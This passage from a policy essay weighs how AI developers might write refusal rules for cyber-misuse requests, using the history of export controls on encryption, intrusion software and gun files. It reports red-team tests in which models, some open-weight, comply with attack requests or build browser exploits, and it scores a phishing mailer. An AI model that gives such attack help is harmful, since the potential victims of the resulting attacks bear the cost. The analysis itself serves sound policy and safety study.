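The administration relaxed the rules in steps. In 1997 it eased exports for banking. In 1998 it dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products and allowed their export almost anywhere after a single review. In January 2000 it allowed the export of products with keys of any length, after a technical review, to private buyers in every country except seven that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. It also allowed the export of retail products to governments. In October 2000 it largely stopped distinguishing between private and government buyers in 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

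Two of the exemptions from the Wassenaar control lists depend on availability. Ruohonen and Kimppa explain that the lists exclude software in the public domain and software on general retail sale that buyers can install without much help. Once anyone can buy or copy a program, requiring one exporter to get a licence doesn't keep it from anyone. The members did not fully trust this reasoning for information security software, which the retail exclusion doesn't cover. From December 1998, a separate rule for mass-market encryption required members to review exports of products with keys longer than 64 bits.

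About ten years later, the Wassenaar members also exempted products that use encryption only to support their main function, such as a video game that encrypts its connection to a server. The exemption didn't cover products whose main job is communication, networking, computing or information security. It depends on what buyers want the product for, unlike the retail and public-domain exemptions, which depend on how easily they can get it.

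Historians disagree about why the controls fell, and probably no single cause was enough. Ruohonen and Kimppa cite earlier work that points to the end of the Cold War, the growth of computing and global trade, and the rise of open-source software, whose code anyone may copy. They also think the European Union mattered, since it abolished controls on encryption trade between its members in 2000, and they describe the Bernstein case as a sign that the trend had turned against the controls.

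In *On 40-bit encryption*, a contributor to a cryptographers' mailing list doubts that Bernstein's case was the only factor. As the contributor remembers it, the case affected only the publication of source code, not the sale of finished browsers, and it also mattered that banks were starting to demand 128-bit browsers. The legal point is not quite right, because the 1999 panel left in place an order that also covered finished products. But the panel's ruling never became final, and the pressure from customers was real.

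Congress added to that pressure. A 1999 bill to relax the controls gained 258 co-sponsors, more than half the House of Representatives. It would have written the availability test into law by requiring the Commerce Department to permit an export if a foreign supplier already sold comparable encryption without effective restrictions. Five committees produced conflicting versions and the bill died. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, lobbying by industry and privacy groups had been growing by the time the administration announced its own relaxation in September 1999.

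### Whether the controls were futile

On one reading, the export controls on strong encryption achieved nothing useful, because a foreign government or a careful criminal could buy it abroad or find it in print. American companies lost sales to foreign rivals, and their foreign customers got weak protection. The controls hurt Americans too. Industry argued that making separate domestic and foreign products was impracticable, and *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, from the Washington think tank New America, notes that export policy significantly affected the encryption available at home. Some of the damage outlasted the rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use the old export-grade encryption.

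Defenders of the controls can reply that they delayed the use of strong encryption abroad by years. Most people use software as it comes, so a 40-bit default in a popular browser would have left much foreign traffic open to a well-equipped eavesdropper through most of the 1990s, even though any user could have looked for something stronger. The United States has not made public how much intelligence it gained this way, so nobody outside the government can say whether the delay was worth it.

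The two interpretations concern different people. The controls did little to keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it, but they denied a good deal of protection to people who never thought about it. The policy therefore failed early if the NSA mainly wanted to read careful people's communications, but it may have worked until the end of the decade if the agency wanted to read everyone else's.

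The second reading supports refusals less than it seems to. Weak encryption stayed in use because people with weak browsers usually didn't know about the weakness and so had no reason to switch. Someone refused by a model knows at once and can try another supplier the same day.

### Open-weight models as substitutes

For most software, a misuser's best alternative to a guarded model is now an open-weight one. It is an adequate substitute only if it complies with the request and does the work well enough.

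In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, measured how often models comply with requests for help with cyberattacks. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test's 1,849 prompts, which were written by people and covered eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Six models received the prompts, one message at a time. Another language model judged each answer and counted a violation if the answer was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which was open-weight, produced violations on 44% of prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

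Scale's article concludes that a frontier model "protects no one" when it refuses to explain a port scanner, a program that finds the open connections on a network. The developer who asked loses help, and an attacker moves to a more permissive model. Scale has a commercial interest, since the article advertises its testing service, but the finding that some models refuse too much and others too little is what one would expect from the rest of the evidence.

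The 44% figure comes from one model, and it doesn't measure how often a plain request succeeds, because the prompts included deliberate attempts to win cooperation. The judge also didn't run the code to see whether it worked. Even so, someone intent on misuse needs only one permissive model, so the worst performer matters more than the average.

A US government test shows how a model's compliance depends on the wording of a request. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on a browser component and stated no bad intent. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because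 it tested the model with its trained refusals intact. People can request a general-purpose tool without mentioning a malicious purpose, so the model's refusals would hardly matter for such tools even if they stayed in place.

Capability is harder to summarise, because the size of the gap depends on the measure:

- **Across all tasks.** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the leader, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.
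- **On cyber tasks.** Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, put the top open-weight model in October at the level of the closed frontier half a year or so earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.
- **On secret tests.** *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months where the test data was private and four to six where it was public. Public scores may therefore flatter open-weight models.

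All these gaps are short compared with the decade that American encryption rules lasted. They don't matter for the mailing program, which models several generations old could write. But for work that only the newest models can do, a refusal may keep the capability from misusers for some months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar models without safeguards.

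Some of that preparation time is already at risk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes work in which researchers had GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model used the fixes to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, a closed model's refusal no longer denies attackers the capability, though it may still make the attack slower or less reliable.

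### When "they can get it elsewhere" is a bad argument

A substitute for the refused help may exist but be a poor one. An unskilled misuser can type a request into a chatbot but may not be able to combine three free tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so its user has to rent powerful machines or find a company that hosts it, and that company may also have rules and monitoring.

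Reliability matters most in long tasks. If an attack has 32 steps and each depends on the one before, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the attack in about 72% of attempts. At 95% per step, it completes 19%. A small difference on single questions can become a large one for an agent that works alone. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with a closed model from February as far as step 11 and then stalled. On the browser attacks, CAISI gave it 21% of the available marks, against 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model in the comparison.

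A model can work faster and at a larger scale than older alternatives. A hired programmer might take a week to write one program, while a model can produce a hundred variants in a day. This suggests that AI in general helps misusers, but it doesn't distinguish closed models from open ones, and open-weight models are often cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the last two both Chinese open-weight models. DeepSeek's model got less far, but a misuser with many targets might accept that for about a seventieth of the price of the Claude models.

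A refusal also affects where misuse happens. If the developer of a closed model refuses a request that an open-weight model will fulfil, the misuser may run the open-weight model on a private machine that nobody monitors. For an easily replaced tool like the mailing program, this is a further reason to comply, provided the developer monitors its service.

The most serious objection is that every supplier can make the same argument. If five companies each release a capability because the other four would, misusers can get it from all five, although a joint refusal might have denied it to them. Moonshot used a version of this reasoning in October 2026, when it removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier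 includes closed models, a company could meet this aim and still publish, without any lasting safeguards, an ability that misusers could previously reach only through a guarded service.

A policy writer can limit this problem by separating substitutes that nobody can withdraw, such as published code and downloaded weights, from those that depend on another company's choices. Only the first kind should count fully against refusing, because a rival's permissive chatbot may be stricter next month, and the developer's own refusal might encourage that. The supply of future substitutes can also change. In October 2026, China proposed draft export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

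Availability test results also go out of date quickly. In a July 2026 study by the British and American governments, Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A developer could reasonably have decided that summer that refusing advanced attack work denied misusers something substantial. By December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the new model was level with the best closed models of June on three simulated networks. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, so refusing work of that difficulty might still deny misusers something, but the developer would have to repeat the availability test to know which tasks this applied to.

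## Write the line in terms of what the tool does

If a refusal would deny misusers something, the policy has to describe what the model should decline. It can describe the software by its function and apply that description whatever purpose the user gives, because a misuser can invent a purpose but still has to ask for the functions they need. The item rule in export law is a close equivalent. The Wassenaar members tried to write such a rule for hacking tools in 2013, and the United States did not settle its version until 2022.

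### The 2013 definition

The law and policy website Just Security gives FinFisher as an example of the commercial spyware that the members wanted to keep from repressive governments. FinFisher's parent company marketed it to secret police agencies as a way to secretly install spyware through weaknesses in software updates.

People involved in the negotiations told Just Security that they did not mean to restrict malware or exploits, because security researchers use both. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.) The members therefore defined "intrusion software" but left it off the control list, and listed the systems that surround it instead.

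Under the definition, someone must have specially designed or modified the software to do at least one of these:

- **A:** avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls
- **B:** defeat protective countermeasures, which are techniques that stop a device from running unsafe code

The software must also do at least one of these:

- **C:** extract data from the device, or change data on it
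- **D:** change the normal course of a program so that it runs instructions from outside

Intrusion software is therefore anything that satisfies (A or B) and (C or D). The definition excludes a few kinds of product by name, including debuggers (which programmers use to find faults) and software for tracking lost devices.

The control list then covered equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software. It also covered "technology" (technical know-how) for developing intrusion software. Exporting a console that launched an exploit therefore required a licence, although exporting the exploit itself did not.

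Just Security doubted that this line was clear. A program that installs spyware may differ from an ordinary installer only in the name of the file it installs, and it is hard to tell when a programmer has "specially designed" such code for intrusion.

### What else the words described

In July 2015 Sergey Bratus, a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, sent the US Commerce Department a detailed objection. Bratus (2015) went through the definition and found defensive work that matched nearly every part of it:

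| Wording | What it describes in spyware | Defensive work that also fits |
|---|---|---|
| Defeats protective countermeasures | Getting past the device's defences | Third-party updates for old industrial software, which must override its integrity checks |
| Changes the normal course of a program | Running the spy's instructions | A test exploit that opens the Windows calculator to prove that a flaw is real |
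| Generates intrusion software | Producing new attack code | Tools that find flaws by automatically writing exploits for them |
| Delivers it | Planting the spyware | Rescue tools that break into ransomware to recover the victim's files |
| Operates or communicates with it | Controlling the spyware remotely | Sandboxes, which run captured malware in isolation so that analysts can study it |
| Technology for developing it | Know-how for building spyware | A private explanation of a flaw to the company that has to fix it |

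The clause on technology was especially damaging. The Commerce Department assured researchers that they could still send each other samples of exploits. Bratus replied that a sample is not enough, because the recipient also needs to know why it works. A company that receives only the sample may block that sample without fixing the underlying flaw. But an explanation that is good enough to fix the flaw can also be used to write new exploits for it, so no description of its content could separate the two uses.

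Some of his examples are weaker than others. He listed Metasploit and Nmap, two widely used free security tools, among the software that the American rule would restrict, but the rule did not apply to published software, though it would have applied to commercial products that do similar work. The Commerce Department also denied that the rule covered antivirus software or programs that update themselves. Even without these examples, the table contained enough legitimate work to show that the wording was too broad.

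### The American proposal

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, proposed its version of the rule in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Exporters would need a licence for every destination except Canada. The bureau acknowledged that the entry covered products for penetration testing, in which a company has its own systems attacked to find their weaknesses. It promised a favourable review for some exports, such as those to American companies' subsidiaries in most countries, and expected to issue broad licences. But by default it would refuse a licence for any product with "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities".

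A rootkit changes an operating system from within, often to hide something, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The bureau treated both as signs that a product was offensive by design. Bratus objected that antivirus programs also use rootkit techniques, and that their techniques are likely to be "structurally indistinguishable" from those in malware. He also pointed out that "zero-day" describes what other people know about a flaw. An exploit can therefore stop being a zero-day without any change to its code.

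The rule had no exception for transfers within a company. Iván Arce, a security expert whom Bratus consulted, gave the example of an administrator at an American company's foreign subsidiary who wants to test 3,000 devices for a newly announced flaw. Headquarters owns a suitable testing product but would need a licence to send it. Arce expected getting the licence to take days to several weeks, during which attackers could be using the flaw. Headquarters could instead run the test from the United States, but might have to weaken the subsidiary's defences to let the traffic in.

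The bureau received almost 300 comments. Its later notice in the Federal Register (2021) groups the complaints into three: the entries covered more than the drafters intended, they put a heavy licensing burden on legitimate trade, and the clause on technology could cripple research. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that Symantec and FireEye, two large security companies, thought the definition also covered their own security products, which modify a system's code to monitor it. Privacy International, itself a critic of the spyware trade, found in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) that the text lacked clear protections for security research.

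The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal. Much of the proposal's breadth came from the text that the members had agreed in 2013, so redrafting the US rule could not have solved the whole problem. According to the law firm Steptoe (2021), the Commerce Secretary told industry groups in March 2016 that the United States had asked the other members to drop some of the controls. The negotiations failed that year but succeeded in December 2017.

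### Exemptions for defenders

The members made three changes in 2017. They changed "operation" and "communication with" to "command and control", which made the entry less likely to cover a sandbox that only runs and monitors malware. They excluded basic software updates, as long as the system's owner or administrator authorises them and the result is not itself a listed tool or intrusion software. They also exempted technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response".

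Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for getting it fixed, or analysing it with them, so that it can be fixed. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. The exclusion for updates depends partly on the owner's permission. Only the change to "command and control" is purely about what the software does.

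Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who helped negotiate the new text, says in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement’s latest language is making security researchers very happy* that specialists call this approach "end-use decontrol". Arms control officials dislike it because they think exporters can easily get around it. The American negotiators persuaded the others with technical examples of work the old text would obstruct. One was the response to the worldwide WannaCry attack of 2017, in which researchers in different countries shared the attack technology with one another. Moussouris thinks such incidents were frequent enough to overwhelm any licensing system.

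### License Exception ACE

The United States adopted the revised controls in an interim rule in October 2021 and amended it in May 2022. The rule keeps a broad description of the tools but adds License Exception ACE (for Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send them to most destinations without applying for a licence. The official text, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, withdraws the exception in four situations:

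- **Embargoed countries.** Nobody can use ACE to export to a short list of countries, which in 2021 were Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.
- **Certain governments.** Exports to the governments of a longer list of countries, including China, generally need a licence, as do exports to people acting for those governments.
- **Private buyers in some of those countries.** These exports also need a licence, unless the buyer is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or an American company's subsidiary, or the export is for vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
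- **Known misuse.** ACE is unavailable if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool to interfere with a computer system without its owner's permission.

Only the last condition describes the harm itself, and it depends on permission, which isn't a property of the software.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) acknowledges that much penetration testing software still fits the description of a listed tool. Most of it can be exported because the buyer or the use qualifies, or because another part of the rules covers it. The rules treat training the same way. An American company can train the incident responders of a business partner in China without a licence, but it needs one if Chinese officials will attend. To decide whether a course qualifies for the exemptions, the bureau considers the technical content the trainer will hand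 over, but also who will receive the training, why, and what they will do with it.

A purely technical classification also created a loophole. Tools with encryption came under a separate licence exception, which lacked the bar on known misuse. An exporter could have escaped that bar by adding encryption to a hacking tool. The bureau closed the loophole in the amended rule by adding the same bar to the encryption exception (Federal Register, 2022). A model developer would face a similar problem if a user could avoid a refusal by asking for one extra feature.

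### Whether the final text worked

Many defenders were satisfied. In 2015 Moussouris had told SC Media, a security trade publication, that the original text would act as "a dragnet" and she wanted it removed. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, she described the 2017 text as a victory "not of perfection, but of progress". When the American rule came out in 2021, she told the security company Duo that it honoured the exemptions. She had helped write the changes she was praising, but others agreed with her. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) welcomed the protection for researchers who share botnets' control tools to shut down these networks of hijacked computers.

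The 2021 rule drew 12 public comments, compared with almost 300 for the 2015 proposal. The drop suggests that the exemptions removed most of the industry's reasons to object, though some people may have tired of the subject after six years.

The remaining complaints were mostly about the work of figuring out whether an exemption applies. Steptoe estimated that the rule restricted only "a small sliver" of activity but made the whole sector check its exports. One company warned that researchers would have to ask about a person's government connections before discussing a flaw with them. The bureau agreed that this would sometimes be necessary and kept the requirement. In 2017, Symantec still thought the basic definition was far too broad.

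None of this shows that the controls kept spyware from repressive governments, which was their original purpose. The defenders' satisfaction suggests that the final text did them little harm, but that could also be true of a rule that restricted very little.

The episode shows policy writers the risk of describing a general-purpose tool by function alone. Such a description also covers defenders who use the same tool, and the drafter can exclude them only with exemptions based on use and user. An official flowchart from the Bureau of Industry and Security starts with what the item is, then moves to where it is going and who will receive it. The technical description identifies the exports that need a closer look, and the later steps determine which of them need a licence. A refusal policy that copied only the description would turn away penetration testers along with spyware makers. Copying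 the whole rule would require information about users that a model usually can't check.

### A description that caused less trouble

The 2013 agreement also covered systems for monitoring internet traffic, and that entry drew far fewer objections. It applies only to systems that work on a network the size of a national backbone, where they analyse traffic, extract messages and data about them, and index the results. The systems must also be specially designed to search for individuals by details such as a name or an email address, and to map their relationships.

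Few honest customers need a system that does all this at once. The bureau explains that ordinary firewalls fall outside the entry because they protect smaller networks and mostly don't search for named people. The drafters still excluded systems designed for marketing, an exemption based on use, and several companies later found the entry hard to interpret. But the entry shows that a description by function can work if it requires a combination of functions that hardly any honest customers want.

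A policy writer could try the same approach with the mailing program. "Software that collects addresses and sends mail" describes many marketing products. Adding that the program disguises the sender and varies its messages to get past spam filters would leave few honest users covered by the description. This narrower description protects honest users but makes the refusal easier to avoid, because a phishing crew could still get the plain program and add the other functions itself.

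### Five judgements about a request

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, proposed a more flexible method in February 2026. Their framework for cybersecurity requests also sets aside the user's stated purpose, but it weighs the benefits of a request as well as its dangers. Raters judge each request on five points:

| Part | What the rater judges | Scale |
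|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None, minimal, meaningful, full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the user were hostile | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would show | Non-expert, apprentice, practitioner, expert |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible, moderate, significant, essential |
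| Expected frequency among legitimate users | How often honest people would make such a request | Five levels, from extremely rare to extremely common |

The paper illustrates the first part with a series of requests about one company's code. Checking the code for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security flaws contributes a little. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully. If the model also finds vulnerable targets and attacks them, it has done nearly all the work of the attack.

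The five parts come from comparing the danger of an answer with its value to defenders. The danger depends on how much the answer raises the chance that an attack succeeds and how much harm the attack would do. Contribution and complexity together estimate the increase in that chance, since help with a difficult task makes more difference to an attacker. The value to defenders depends on how much the answer helps and how many people need it. Complexity matters here too, because help with difficult tasks lets less experienced defenders do more. A high complexity score therefore doesn't favour either refusing or complying.

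Linder and colleagues measure the danger of a single answer but the defensive value across all users, because they argue that a few capable attackers cause most of the harm. This leaves out how many misusers make the request. They suggest adding the frequency of illegitimate use later, and accept that the ratio of legitimate to illegitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone.

### How experts built it

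Security experts wrote requests that ranged from harmless to plainly malicious, then labelled them on a draft set of properties, ignoring any stated intent. They then looked for counterexamples, pairs of requests with the same labels that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such a pair, they changed the definitions or added a property. They also dropped properties that didn't help, and they stopped when they could find no obvious counterexamples.

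The method distinguishes between two requests that three established classifications of attack techniques put in the same category. Both ask how to make software run automatically at start-up, one on a Windows computer and the other on Cisco network equipment. The experts rated the Windows request low in risk, simple and quite common. They rated the Cisco request medium in risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because intruders are harder to detect on such equipment.

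Linder and colleagues present the result as organised expert judgement, not objective measurement. The experts mostly agreed about contribution, but they found frequency highly subjective because each had worked with different technologies. They also disagreed about whether one task required an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues recommend using several raters and estimating frequency from real usage data. A developer would also need a way to label requests automatically, which the paper doesn't provide.

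A small disagreement about how to rate a request can change whether a policy allows it. The paper applies three example policies to a request with a meaningful contribution, medium risk, expert complexity and quite common honest use. Two of the policies allow the request if its defensive benefit is rated significant, but only one does if the benefit is rated moderate.

Technical complexity is also an imperfect substitute for the availability test. The paper argues that a simple answer may give an attacker little beyond what an internet search would. But a complex answer doesn't necessarily give them more, because people publish sophisticated tools for free. A policy that relied on complexity alone would overestimate how much refusing to provide those tools denies an attacker.

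### Scoring the mailing program

The framework distinguishes well between the bare mailing program and a finished phishing campaign. In the first case the model writes a program with an empty template. In the second it also writes a message that poses as a bank, builds a false login page, chooses the recipients and sends the mail. A plausible set of scores would be:

| Part | Bare program | Finished campaign |
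|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | Minimal or meaningful | Full or nearly full |
| Offensive risk | Low to medium | Medium |
| Technical complexity | Non-expert | Apprentice |
| Defensive benefit | Negligible | Negligible, or moderate as a test of a company's own staff |
| Expected frequency among legitimate users | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Contribution and frequency account for most of the difference, and both favour allowing the bare program and refusing the campaign. Defensive benefit is less useful because it counts only improvements to security. The recruiter's program saves him days of work but protects nobody, so its defensive benefit is rated negligible.

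This could mislead a policy writer who applied the framework to software in general. The strictest example policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues rate converting a folder of pictures to another format as negligible in defensive benefit, so the policy would refuse it. They acknowledge that the policy is too restrictive, and they designed the framework for security work, where defence is the main honest purpose. For other software, the policy writer should replace defensive benefit with the benefit of all honest uses.

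The scores also don't distinguish between writing a program and running it. The paper points this out and suggests a sixth property, so that a developer could allow a model to write code but not to carry out the same actions itself. The distinction would matter a good deal for the mailing program, because only a model that sends the mail needs the message and the addresses.

### A component with many uses

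When a component could serve several attacks, Linder and colleagues tell raters to score it by the most it could contribute to any reasonable one. The mailing program contributes little to an elaborate break-in that merely begins with an email. But it does most of the technical work for a fraudster who sends fake invoices and otherwise needs only some text and a bank account. The rule therefore raises the program's score from minimal to meaningful.

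The rule prevents a rater from dismissing a dangerous component because most of its uses are minor. With a very general tool, however, it can exaggerate the danger. Suppose that the program could serve three schemes, with contribution as a share of the work and harm in arbitrary units:

| Scheme | Contribution | Harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted advertising | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fake invoices | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
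| A break-in at a hospital | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 |

If the rater multiplies contribution by harm for each scheme and takes the highest result, the program scores 50. The average is about 19. But if the rater records the highest contribution and the highest harm separately, multiplying them gives 0.8 × 1,000, or 800. That is 16 times the worst real case, because it combines the program's large contribution to a nuisance with the harm from a break-in to which the program contributes very little.

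The paper's theoretical discussion avoids this mistake because it estimates contribution and harm together for each attack before combining the results. But the final framework gives each request only one label for contribution and one for risk. A policy writer who uses the framework for general-purpose tools should have raters name the attack they have in mind and score both contribution and risk for that attack.

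Splitting the work across requests leads to the opposite error. A page reader, a list cleaner and a mail sender would probably each score as a minimal contribution, although together they make up the mailing program. Linder and colleagues call judgements of single prompts "necessary but not sufficient" for this reason. Even a service that linked requests from the same person would miss the danger if it scored each request alone. Irregular's summary of the work, *Same Request, Different Outcome*, lists scoring sequences of requests as future research.

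## Guard the step where a general tool is given a harmful target

A refusal policy can let the model write a general tool, such as a scanner or a mailing program, for anyone who asks, but have it decline to supply the data, target or setting that would make the tool harmful. This avoids the main fault of the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which was its breadth. Between 2020 and 2022 the US Commerce Department wrote four much narrower rules, each of which requires a licence for only one particular form or function of a technology.

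### Files for printing guns

A 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine can make a door handle or the frame of a pistol, depending on the file someone loads into it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020) requires a licence to post a file on the internet if it is "ready for insertion" into a machine that will make a complete firearm, its frame or its receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism).

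Under the rule, anyone may still publish books and magazines about gunmaking or discuss how to do it, and Americans may pass the files to one another by hand or by post inside the United States. The bureau argued that the danger came from easy, untraceable distribution over the internet, not from library books. It also argued that restricting such a file doesn't violate the right to free expression, because the file is functional: it makes a machine turn raw material into a gun. This distinction resembles the one between book and diskette in Philip Karn's encryption case.

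The rule's reach depends largely on the word "ready". Everytown, a group that campaigns against gun violence, objected in *The Commerce Department Could Hold the Key* that someone could post an ordinary design file with a link to free software that quickly converts it for a printer. The group wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to delete the phrase containing "ready" or, if it thought the rule already covered such files, to say so. In answers to exporters' questions, the bureau (2021) explained that the rule does cover a design file if software can convert it "with no or minimal additional information or manipulation". Coverage therefore depends on how much work remains before a machine can use the file, whatever its format.

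One question was whether someone could avoid the rule by posting part of a file and supplying the rest later. The bureau cited its general bans on evasion and conspiracy, its power to request records, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. A model that receives half of a split request can't rely on any of these.

The same document contains an example of the availability test. The bureau stopped requiring licences for know-how about bayonets because so many people already have it that a licence requirement was unlikely to work. It did not apply this reasoning to gun files, which need a licence even if they have been online for years. The bureau's policy is to deny applications to post them, since posting a file on the open internet counts as exporting it to every country, including those under embargo.

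The control took effect in May 2021 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021), after an appeals court lifted an injunction. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security imposes EAR restrictions* reported at the time that gun files were as common as ever on sharing sites. Five years later, *3D Printed Weapons Keep Showing Up in Crime* described arrests in several American states and in Britain, and a Brazilian police operation against an international network that distributed files and parts. California has sued websites that host the files, and Washington State has passed a law against distributing them. *Lawmakers Reignite Effort to Block Online Sharing of 3D Printed Gun Files* covers a 2025 Senate bill, with 21 co-sponsors, that would ban distributing the files online.

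None of this proves that the export rule failed. Nobody knows how many more files would be online without it, and it was never meant to stop Americans from sharing them at home. But many of the files were already circulating before the rule began, so it probably has little effect on anyone determined to find them.

### Three other narrow listings

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers software that trains a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to find objects in images of the ground. The software needs a licence only if it does all of the following:

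- lets the user pick out examples of an object through a graphical interface
- adjusts those examples to a common scale, colour and orientation
- trains the network on them
- uses the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

The entry does not cover image recognition in general, or any product that lacks one of the four functions. A programmer who replaced the graphical interface with typed commands would apparently have avoided the restriction. The entry comes close to guarding a targeting step, because it covers the software only if the user can tell it what to look for. But the object could be a house or a vehicle, so the description fits software that an aid agency uses to count damaged homes as well as software that an army uses to look for trucks.

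The listing would also lapse after a year unless the bureau extended it, and meanwhile the United States planned to ask the other Wassenaar members to adopt it. Visual Compliance's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) records a one-year extension in January 2021. By that October, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it had listed 37 emerging technologies since 2018, all but one through international agreements. The exception was presumably the image software. A control that one country applies alone has the same weakness as the old encryption rules, because foreign companies can still sell a similar product.

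The October 2021 rule did have international backing. It covers software for nucleic acid synthesisers, which are machines that make DNA or related molecules to order. The members of the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, had agreed that year to control this software. According to the Federal Register, the software must be designed for synthesisers on the control list and be "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data".

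One commenter objected to the words "capable of", because an exporter might not know everything its product could do, and wanted more weight on what the software was designed for. The bureau replied that a rule limited to software designed to generate pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". This seems right, since someone planning harm would use ordinary laboratory software. The rule therefore guards the step where a digital sequence becomes a physical molecule, whatever the sequence is. Vaccine researchers need that step too, but exports to most Australia Group members generally need no licence, and the bureau expected only about 15 applications. That figure suggests a light burden on honest trade, but it does not show that the rule has kept the software from anyone dangerous.

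The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) includes an entry for chip-design software. The entry covers only software specially designed for chips with an advanced type of transistor, in which the gate (the part that controls the current) completely surrounds the channel that the current flows through. Chipmakers need this design for their smallest and fastest chips. The software must also either turn a description of a circuit into a finished layout or optimise its power use or timing. The entry restricts an advanced capability rather than a harmful use, because a phone and a military satellite can contain the same kind of transistor.

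Even this narrow text was hard to apply. The bureau acknowledged that companies don't divide their design tools by type of chip, and that trade secrets could make it hard to tell what a given tool was "specially designed" for. It delayed the entry by 60 days and asked industry which features were particularly suited to the new transistor. The drafters had identified the product that worried them before they knew whether any software feature corresponded to it.

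| Software | What needs a licence | What stays free | A way round the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun files | Posting files that are ready for a machine | Books, discussion, sharing by hand or post inside the US | Post a design that still needs real work |
| Image analysis | Tools with all four functions | Other image recognition | Leave out one function |
| DNA synthesis | Software for listed machines that can design and build working genetic elements | Software without that ability | Use a machine that isn't on the list |
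| Chip design | Tools specially designed for one type of transistor | Tools for other types | Adapt a general design tool |

The image-analysis entry is the narrowest and probably the easiest to avoid. The synthesiser entry depends on what the software can do, which makes it harder to avoid but also means it covers a larger number of honest users. The gun-file rule is the only one with much public evidence of its effect, and that evidence is discouraging.

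### How much work remains

The bureau's explanation of "ready" suggests a test that a policy writer can apply to any general-purpose tool. Assume that the misuser already has the finished tool. How much skilled work still lies between the tool and the harm, and does the misuser need the model to do it? If *w* is the time that the work takes with the best alternative to the model, and *v* is the time it takes with the model, then refusing the targeting step costs the misuser

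*w* − *v*

Some invented figures show how the result can vary:

| Remaining work | Without the model | With the model | Cost of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one setting | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Adapt a flaw-finding tool to attack an unfamiliar product | 400 hours | 20 hours | 380 hours |
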